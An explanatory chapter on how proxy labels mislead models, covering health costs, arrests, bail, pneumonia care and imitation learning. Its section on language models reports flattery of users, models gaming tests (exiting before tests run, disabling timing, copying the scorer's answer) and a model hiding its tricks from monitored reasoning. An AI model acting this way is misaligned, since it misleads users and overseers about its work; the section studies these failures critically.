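Let H be a patient's need and Y the recorded label, both on the same scale. Let b(x) be the average of Y − H among patients with features x. Developers who predict a quantity often train with squared loss, the square of the gap between prediction and label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the lowest squared loss comes from predicting the average label for each kind of patient:

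f*(x) = E[Y | x] = E[H | x] + b(x)

Suppose clerks mistype bills at random, and the errors average to zero for every kind of patient. Then b(x) is zero, and the model still learns to predict need, though it takes more records to average out the noise. A constant error, such as an extra 500 dollars on every bill, is nearly as harmless for a hospital that only ranks patients, because their order stays the same.

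The trouble starts when b(x) varies with the features. If patients who live far from a clinic skip appointments, their bills understate their need, and a model that knows their postcode will learn to predict the low bills. Its squared error about need is

E[(f(X) − H)²] = E[Var(H | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[H | X])²]

The first term is the variation in need among patients with identical features, which no model using those features can predict. As the data grow and the model improves, f approaches f*, and the second term approaches E[b(X)²] instead of zero.

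Suppose patient A has four chronic conditions that each cost $2,000 a year to treat, while patient B has six that each cost $1,000 because B gets less care. A model that predicts spending perfectly would predict $8,000 for A and $6,000 for B. If the extra-care programme has one place left and allocates it by predicted spending, the place goes to A, who is less ill, even though the model's test error is zero. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what could still go wrong. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues named this kind of thought experiment the Oracle Test.

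### Health costs and health need

Many American health systems run extra-care programmes like the manager's and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict total medical costs in the next. At the academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, while one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

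Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same costs, and then whether they had the same health.

The tool predicted cost well but health badly. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so this count is itself a proxy that depends on access to care. However, laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with higher blood pressure, worse-controlled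 diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. Whatever the causes, b(x) differed by race. The tool could reproduce this difference without data on race because it was trained on claims that reflected it.

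The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These swaps used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which no tool would know in advance. So 46.5% is a better indication of the size of the disparity than of what a new model could achieve.

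The researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The table shows what share of all the costs and illness among patients held out of training came from the 3% whom each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
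| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own label better than the other two models do, and predicts the other labels passably. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could defend any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, and the group chosen for chronic conditions has 41% more of these conditions than the group chosen for cost.

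Doctors, who had the final say for most patients, corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs would have made that share 17.2%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

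Cost was an understandable target because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten such tools by how well they predicted cost. The study also doesn't establish whether the programme helps the sickest patients most, as the tool's users assumed.

### Arrest and crime

A hospital can look up diagnoses, but a court that wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime has only records of arrests, charges and convictions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that using rearrest as a proxy for reoffending is a human decision, and that the two can involve different kinds of crime. For example, someone unlikely to commit a violent crime may be very likely to be arrested for drug possession.

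Suppose a person with features x has a probability p(x) of committing an offence, and police make an arrest for a share c(x) of such offences. Ignoring wrongful arrests,

P(arrest | x) = p(x) c(x)

If 30% of offences led to arrest everywhere, arrest would understate everyone's risk of offending by the same factor, and the ranking of people by risk would stay the same. But suppose one man has a 20% risk of offending in a district where half of offences lead to arrest, and another has a 30% risk in a district where a quarter do. Their arrest risks are 10% and 7.5%, so a model that predicts arrest accurately ranks the safer man as more dangerous.

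Evidence of this kind of error is fairly strong for drug offences. Researchers in Seattle found that police concentrated on certain areas, and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than White people who did. Many evaluators of risk scores have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) tested whether these arrests are a safer proxy for offending. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim.

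Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, the opposite of the drug pattern. Much of the difference came from lower arrest rates in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with regression, but the direction of the effect depended on which crimes they included.

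So no single correction factor for race would convert arrest counts into offence counts. The data also include only crimes that the police knew about, so the true share of offences that lead to arrest is probably even lower. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, note that most research on racial bias in risk assessment tools treats arrest as an unbiased measure of crime.

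### When extra information makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding features to a model can make it worse at predicting the true outcome when the label is biased. Developers usually include every feature they have, reasoning that the model can ignore the useless ones.

Suppose two people each have three past arrests. One lives where half of offences lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed about six offences. The other lives where a quarter do, and has probably committed about twelve. Past behaviour only partly predicts future behaviour, so suppose the first goes on to commit seven offences and the second ten. They can expect 3.5 and 2.5 arrests. A model given their arrest records and where they live predicts those arrests correctly but ranks the two people in the wrong order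 for offending. A model given only their arrest records predicts three arrests for each, which is less accurate about arrests but closer to the truth about offending.

The general result compares a simple model, which uses features X, with a fuller one that adds a feature Z. Both predict the proxy as well as their features allow. Let G be the amount by which Z lowers the squared error on the proxy. Let C be the average covariance, among people with the same X, between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome. Then

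change in squared error on the true outcome = G − 2C

If the label is the true outcome, C equals G and the error falls by G, which is the usual argument for adding features. If C is zero or negative, the error rises. In the example, G is 0.25 and C is −0.75, so adding the neighbourhood raises the squared error in predicting offending by 1.75. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra features help as usual when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, so the damage comes from systematic error in the proxy.

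They tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The data recorded who was rearrested but not who reoffended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved predictions of crime if people arrested there offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and worsened them if they offended sufficiently more. The arrest data can't show which is true.

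The health data allow a firmer test because they include later diagnoses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data built to preserve patients' privacy. One model used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

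### Goodhart's law

In these cases the proxy was flawed from the start, but a proxy can also become a worse guide because people rely on it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

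People may change their behaviour to raise a score, but part of the effect needs no such response. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among candidates with score s, average quality is

E[quality | s] = s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality and error have equal variance, candidates who score 4 have an average quality of 2, because high scores reflect luck as well as quality. Stricter selection still raises average quality, but by half as much as the scores suggest. It may not help if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, because the most extreme scores then come mostly from errors. A proxy that works on ordinary cases may also fail on the unusual ones that a strong search finds.

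### Language models trained on approval

Developers of chatbots face the search problem in an acute form. A language model is a program that generates text, and its developers want answers that are true and useful, for which no label exists at scale. So they ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), under the assumption that

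P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance of being preferred. Fitting the scores is ordinary supervised learning, with people's choices as the labels. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model's scores are a proxy for people's approval, which is itself a proxy for answer quality.

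Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens at the second step in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best, the true score followed

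R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures the distance from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons softened the decline. Because a model stood in for the judges, the experiment says nothing about the other gap, between what people approve of and what is good for them.

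Flattery can make people prefer an answer without making it more correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and that people sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. A reward model that learned to score flattery highly would therefore be good at predicting its label, which is human preference.

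In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic evaluations, and users in a trial release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial.

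Myra Cheng and colleagues measured the harm in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Because participants preferred the answers that benefited them less, collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the problem worse.

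### Rewards that a computer can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace approval with an automatic check that flattery can't influence, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. But passing the tests is still a proxy for doing what the user asked. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs exit before the tests ran, with a signal that counted as success. When the researchers also penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it kept using some of them but stopped mentioning them, so the written reasoning was no longer a useful sign of cheating.

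METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model in June 2025. In a task to speed up a program, o3 searched the scoring software for the answer that software had already computed, and disabled part of the timing so that its solution seemed fast. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating more cleanly by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail such a test, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version of the benchmark.

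Newer models have since replaced these, and their rates will differ. Even without deliberate tricks, a test covers only part of what users want. METR reported in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

### Repairs and what they assume

The most direct fix is a better label, as in the manufacturer's combined health index. People who know the field have to choose it and agree on what the programme is for. They also have to assume that the new label's errors vary less with the features than the old one's did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a statistic for evaluating candidate labels before deployment, which compares how learnable the data are for different groups. Among high-risk patients, the statistic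 differed sharply between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not significantly when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed whichever label the researchers used. The choice of label is easier to question if the makers of a dataset write it down. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks them to record who chose the labels and how, and to flag proxies as at high risk of bias.

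If no label is clearly best, developers can train a model on one and test its predictions against several. A hospital might check whether the patients with high predicted costs also have more emergencies, abnormal blood tests and diagnoses. Agreement is reassuring only if the labels don't share the same error. Rearrest and reconviction, for example, agree partly because both depend on what the police notice.

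Coston turns this idea into a statistical test. It checks whether a model, recalibrated for each outcome, predicts every acceptable proxy better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. In an admissions example, the test established this with gender as the forbidden outcome, but not with race. Failing to establish it is inconclusive, and passing rules out only the forbidden outcome the tester named. A spending model could pass with race as the forbidden outcome and still put patient A ahead of patient B.

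A measurement model estimates the construct from the recorded data. Guerdan and colleagues stress that nobody can learn such a model from past cases in the usual way, because none of them records the construct, so the model has to rely on assumptions. One method, latent class analysis, combines several labels and assumes that their errors are independent given the true state. This may hold for three doctors who examine a patient separately, but not if they all read the same mistaken note. Another method takes experts' decisions as the truth wherever the experts consistently agree, which fails if they share a prejudice. For crime, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimate how many offences go unobserved and use the estimate to quantify the bias in risk tools.

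When measuring the construct directly is possible but expensive, measuring it in a small sample can help correct a model's estimates. Suppose a model predicts that a clinic's patients have 2.0 chronic conditions on average. Doctors examine 500 of them and find an average of 0.6 more conditions per patient than the model predicted for them, so the corrected average is 2.6. The correction needs no assumption about why the model was wrong, but the 500 have to be a random sample. If the doctors examine only people who turn up for appointments, they will miss many of those whose need goes unrecorded. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a framework for checking proxies, warns that such corrections can leave the bias intact or amplify it if nobody first verifies that the sample is representative.

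No examination will reveal unreported crimes, and Liu and colleagues caution that collecting more data on defendants means more surveillance of them. The remaining option is sensitivity analysis, which means working out how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the decision. The two men above had arrest risks of 10% and 7.5%. The first is more likely to offend only if the share of offences that police solve in his district is less than 1.33 times the share in the other man's district. An analyst who can't measure either share may still know enough about the two districts to judge whether the first share is less than a third higher than the second.

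## Labels shaped by earlier decisions

A label can measure the right thing and still mislead, because earlier decisions affected the records. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so its past decisions hid the outcomes for applicants it turned down. A hospital knows which patients died after treatment, but the treatment itself changed some of those outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

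Suppose a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court later records whether the defendant appeared. Let x be the recorded features, such as age, charge and past arrests, and let v be anything else the judge learns in the courtroom. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 otherwise, and let Y* be 1 if the defendant would miss court when released. The records contain Y* only for defendants who were released (D = 1).

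Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It is common, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial audits. Doctors, for instance, learn test results only for the patients they test.

A model trained on the court's records learns P(Y* = 1 | x, D = 1), the risk among people whom judges chose to release. The court wants the risk among everyone with features x:

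P(Y* = 1 | x) = r(x) P(Y* = 1 | x, D = 1) + [1 − r(x)] P(Y* = 1 | x, D = 0)

Here r(x) is the share of such defendants whom judges release. The records supply everything on the right-hand side except the last probability, the risk among people who stayed in jail.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge can see that 60 of them have relatives in the courtroom and 40 came alone. If released, 10% of the 60 would miss court, as would half of the 40. The judge releases the 60 and detains the 40, so a model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk. When the developers test it on other released defendants, 10% of them miss court, and the model looks perfectly accurate. But if the court then relies on the model and releases everyone with this file, 26 of the 100 will miss court. The model underestimates risk most when judges are best at using information missing from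 the files. If a judge detained people for reasons unrelated to risk, the released defendants would be a representative sample.

Without further assumptions, the analyst can conclude only that the true rate lies between 6% (if none of the detained would miss court) and 46% (if all would). The analyst can get an exact answer only if the recorded features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and judges sometimes release people of every kind. In that case, the analyst can reweight the released defendants by 1/r(x), much as the hospital reweighted its older patients under covariate shift. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses similar conditions to get exact results, and gives only ranges where the decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the records.

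The second condition can fail on its own. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often don't work even if nothing is missing from the file. A bank that never lends to people without a credit history has no repayments from them to reweight. Once the bank adopts a model, the model's cutoff determines whose repayments the bank sees next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which retraining only on accepted applicants pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

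### The New York bail study

Judges differ in how readily they release people, which helps to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose a second judge receives the same mix of defendants and releases 90 of the 100 with identical files (the 60 with relatives present and 30 of the other 40). Of the 90 released, 21 miss court. Only 10 outcomes are now unknown, so if all 100 were released, between 21% and 31% would miss court.

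In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this variation to test whether a model could improve on the decisions of judges in New York City. Their data covered 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. If judges had good private reasons to think these defendants were safe, we would expect far fewer of them to have missed court.

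To compare the model with judges more generally, Kleinberg and colleagues started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss court, while stricter judges with similar caseloads release 800, and 95 miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the 100 defendants with the highest risk scores from the lenient judges' 900, and count them as jailed. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, 75 of the remaining 800 did too, compared with 95 of the 800 released by the stricter judges. The comparison uses only released defendants, for whom the court recorded whether they appeared.

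The method, called contraction, requires lenient and strict judges to face similar defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, checked this and found that the city assigned judges to cases almost at random within a given courtroom and shift. But contraction evaluates the model only in combination with a lenient judge, who has access to v and has already detained the 100 people who seemed most worrying. The model only chooses whom to detain next. The method can't show what would happen if a model released someone whom even the lenient judges would have jailed.

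The study's famous figures come from a simulation covering all defendants, in which the model cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures. The researchers had to assign outcomes to jailed defendants whom the model would release, and they based these on released defendants with similar files. Selective labels make that step doubtful. The researchers reported that gains remained under more pessimistic assumptions, but the percentages are less reliable than the contraction results.

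Another objection is that a judge may knowingly accept more risk from a young defendant, or less from someone facing a serious charge, and this would look like a mistake in a model based only on court attendance. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that the bail study's comparison of pooled decisions assumes that judges' preferences don't depend on the defendant's characteristics, and that all judges have the same preferences and the same private information.

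Rambachan's own test drops these assumptions and examines each judge separately. It groups defendants by characteristics that a judge might reasonably care about, such as race and age. Within each group, it uses more lenient judges' records to set an upper limit on how often the people a judge detained would have failed to appear. If people the judge released failed to appear more often than that, no private information could justify the judge's choices. Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases and found that at least 20% made systematic mistakes. Those judges responded too little to the difference in risk between defendants at the two extremes.

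This finding is more modest than the bail study's, but more robust. It still assumes that the analyst has listed all the characteristics that affect a judge's preferences. If judges were also weighing, say, a defendant's unrecorded family circumstances, some of their apparent mistakes might be deliberate. The policy conclusions are also more modest. Rambachan estimates that replacing the mistaken judges' decisions only for the highest- and lowest-risk defendants would do at least as well as the existing system, and up to 20% better on a worst-case measure that combines missed court dates with detention. Replacing all of those judges' decisions could do up to 25% worse, depending on how the two harms are weighted. All of these data predate New York's 2019 reforms, which changed when judges could set bail.

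In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes new methods for such evaluations from Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. D’Amour says the evaluations are difficult because their data come from the decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve. Using data from several decision-makers doesn't remove this difficulty. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when differences between decision-makers would determine a model's error exactly, but calls the necessary assumptions overly strong, so in most courts an honest estimate of that error will be a range.

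### Asthma and pneumonia

A model trained on hospital records that contain every patient's outcome can still misjudge risk, because treatment has already changed those outcomes. The standard example is the asthma case that Lipton cited, which comes from a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

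These are excellent results for predicting deaths in hospital, but the project's purpose was to predict who would be safe at home, and all 14,199 patients were in hospital.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team noticed the problem. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. Another program learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate low.

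In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the doctors called that explanation probable. They also suggested that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner. The difference matters if a hospital sends asthmatic patients home, because they would lose the benefit of intensive care but keep the benefit of having come in early.

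The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. It knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get unusually aggressive treatment and so look safe. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form that anyone could see and change.

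When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 patients, the asthma pattern reappeared. The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The inputs reflected past decisions as well. Patients with no recorded result for a common blood test had lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model could no longer use missing results to predict risk.

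Someone who edits the asthma weight still has to choose a new value. Setting it to zero gives an asthmatic patient the same risk as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is too low if the doctors were right. The test set can't help because it comes from the same hospitals and, as Caruana (2022) notes, a model scores better on it by reproducing these patterns. Caruana adds that the unedited model would be a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients usually receive, and asthma does lower the risk under that care.

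### Risk with and without treatment

The insurer and the doctor need different quantities, which statisticians separate by giving each patient two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if the patient would die with intensive care, and Y(0) be 1 if the patient would die without it. Only one of the two ever happens. If e(x) is the share of patients with features x who get intensive care, a model trained on ordinary records learns

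E[Y | x] = e(x) E[Y(1) | x, treated] + [1 − e(x)] E[Y(0) | x, untreated]

A doctor deciding whether a patient can do without intensive care needs the baseline risk, E[Y(0) | x]. Choosing the patients who would gain most from treatment also requires E[Y(1) | x]. Some invented numbers show how far apart the quantities can be. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose doctors chose whom to treat at random within each column.

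| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share given intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 5% |
| Risk of death without it, E[Y(0) \| x] | 25% | 12% |
| Risk of death in the records, E[Y \| x] | 7% | 10.6% |

A model that learns the last row perfectly will rank asthmatic patients as safer, although without intensive care they are more than twice as likely to die. If the hospital responds by giving intensive care to only 40% of them, their death rate will rise from 7% to 17%. The risks in the second and third rows will stay the same, but the model's prediction will be badly wrong because e(x) has changed. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends predicting the outcome under each possible intervention, since those predictions remain more accurate when an institution changes its policy.

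Hospital records can supply the baseline risk under the same two conditions that the court needed. There must be no unrecorded common cause, meaning that among patients with the same x, whatever else led doctors to choose intensive care had no bearing on who would die without it. And some patients of every kind must have gone untreated. Then

E[Y(0) | x] = E[Y | x, untreated]

and the hospital can simply train a model on its untreated patients.

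Both conditions are hard to meet in medicine. Doctors don't choose at random, and the 10% of asthmatic patients who stayed out of intensive care were probably those who looked least ill. Perhaps only 8% of them died. If the records don't capture how ill patients looked, a model trained on this group would estimate the baseline risk at 8% instead of 25%. Testing the model on other untreated patients wouldn't reveal the error, because doctors selected those patients in the same way.

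Without the first condition, a high treatment rate leaves the baseline risk very uncertain. Even if 25% of the untreated asthmatic patients died, the baseline risk for all asthmatic patients could be anything from 2.5% to 92.5%, because nobody knows what would have happened to the treated 90% without treatment. The data were even less informative for the project's original question. No patient in the study was treated at home, so the second condition failed for everybody, and the records alone could not rule out any risk between 0 and 100% if treated at home. Doctors could reasonably guess that a patient who seemed almost certain to survive in hospital would also do well at home, but this was medical judgement. Cooper and colleagues wrote that such predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

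In 2000, Thomas Marrie and colleagues published a trial of this kind involving 19 Canadian hospitals. It used a simpler pneumonia score that Michael Fine and colleagues had derived from the same 14,199 patients. Hospitals assigned to a treatment plan based on the score admitted 31% of low-risk patients, compared with 49% at the other hospitals, and patients did about equally well in both groups. The trial could show this because it changed where patients received treatment.

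### Models that imitate experts

A model can learn to act by copying an expert instead of predicting outcomes. Its labels are the expert's actions, such as the next word a doctor writes. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that the expert's unrecorded knowledge causes problems for this kind of learning too.

Suppose an infection has two equally common causes, A and B, and each needs a different drug. An expert reads the laboratory result, always prescribes the right drug, and then writes an explanation. The transcripts leave out the laboratory result. A model trained on them has no way to know the cause, so it writes "drug A" half the time, which is a fair guess. The mistake comes in the explanation. In the transcripts, drug A always goes with cause A:

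P(cause A | the expert chose drug A) = 1

But the model's choice was a guess and carries no information about the patient:

P(cause A | the model chose drug A) = P(cause A) = 0.5

The model learned only the first of these probabilities in training. After it produces "drug A", it describes an infection with cause A as if the laboratory had confirmed it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. An ordinary test would not detect it, because developers usually score each predicted word given the preceding words the expert wrote, and the first probability is correct in that case.

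To remedy this, Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's actions as interventions, from which it should infer nothing about the patient's condition. One way to train this is to let the model act and have an expert say what the right action would have been. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, supports the idea. They proved that learners that practise with their own actions during training can recover from early mistakes, while learners trained only on recordings treat those mistakes as if the expert had made them. In several simulated control tasks, learners trained only on recordings performed worse when they were given their own past actions, and often just repeated them.

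Language models have shown similar behaviour. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models often began with a wrong answer and then made false claims to support it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models could often identify the error, but not while continuing from their own wrong answer. This fits Ortega's account, although the experiment didn't isolate an expert's missing knowledge as the cause.

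Zorik Gekhman and colleagues came closer to doing so in 2024. They trained a language model on questions and correct answers, and varied how many of the answers were facts the model hadn't already learned. The model learned these unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers about other facts, including ones it had previously learned. One explanation is that copying answers from people who have knowledge the model lacks teaches it to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the facts.

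Developers now usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. This gives the model practice with its own mistakes, so the error rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. But the practice helps only where the reward distinguishes justified answers from lucky guesses. In the infection example, a reward for naming the right drug would reinforce half of the model's guesses, along with the unfounded explanations that followed them.

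## Error and utility: why fewer mistakes can mean worse decisions

Suppose a hospital's patients resemble those in its records, its label captures what the hospital cares about, and it knows the outcome for every patient. The manager's third assumption, that the error rate weights mistakes as the hospital would, can still be false. The error rate counts every mistake equally, but few hospitals would consider overlooking a gravely ill patient only as bad as giving a place to someone who would have been fine.

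### The threshold for a yes-or-no action

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has probability p of being ill. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (treating a healthy person) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (leaving an ill person untreated). Each is the extra harm compared with the right action for that person, so right decisions cost nothing. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of pC_FN. Treating is therefore better when

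p C_FN > (1 − p) C_FP, that is, when p > p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold p* is 50%, and following it produces the fewest errors. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. The doctor should then treat patients with a 15% risk, although 85 in every 100 of them are healthy. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so the doctor doesn't have to put a value on each mistake separately, but does have to say how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

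The formula assumes that there are only two actions, that the doctor can treat everyone above the threshold, and that the costs are the same for every patient. It also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so about 15% of the patients with a predicted risk of 15% are ill. C_FN depends on how much treatment helps, since a miss does harm only if treatment would have helped, and often nobody has measured this. Finally, the formula assumes that costs are additive, so the two-hundredth false alarm of the week does as much harm as the first. That is doubtful for hospital warning systems. Liu and colleagues warn that the frequent alerts from Epic's first sepsis model could cause alert fatigue, and a clinician who has stopped reading alerts will miss the true ones too.

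### Two models for 1,000 patients

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a miss does as much harm as nine false alarms. Model A rarely raises an alarm, and model B often does. The last column of the table gives the total harm, measured in false alarms.

| | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 | 93% | 550 |
| Model B | 10 | 150 | 84% | 240 |
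| Treat nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | 900 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

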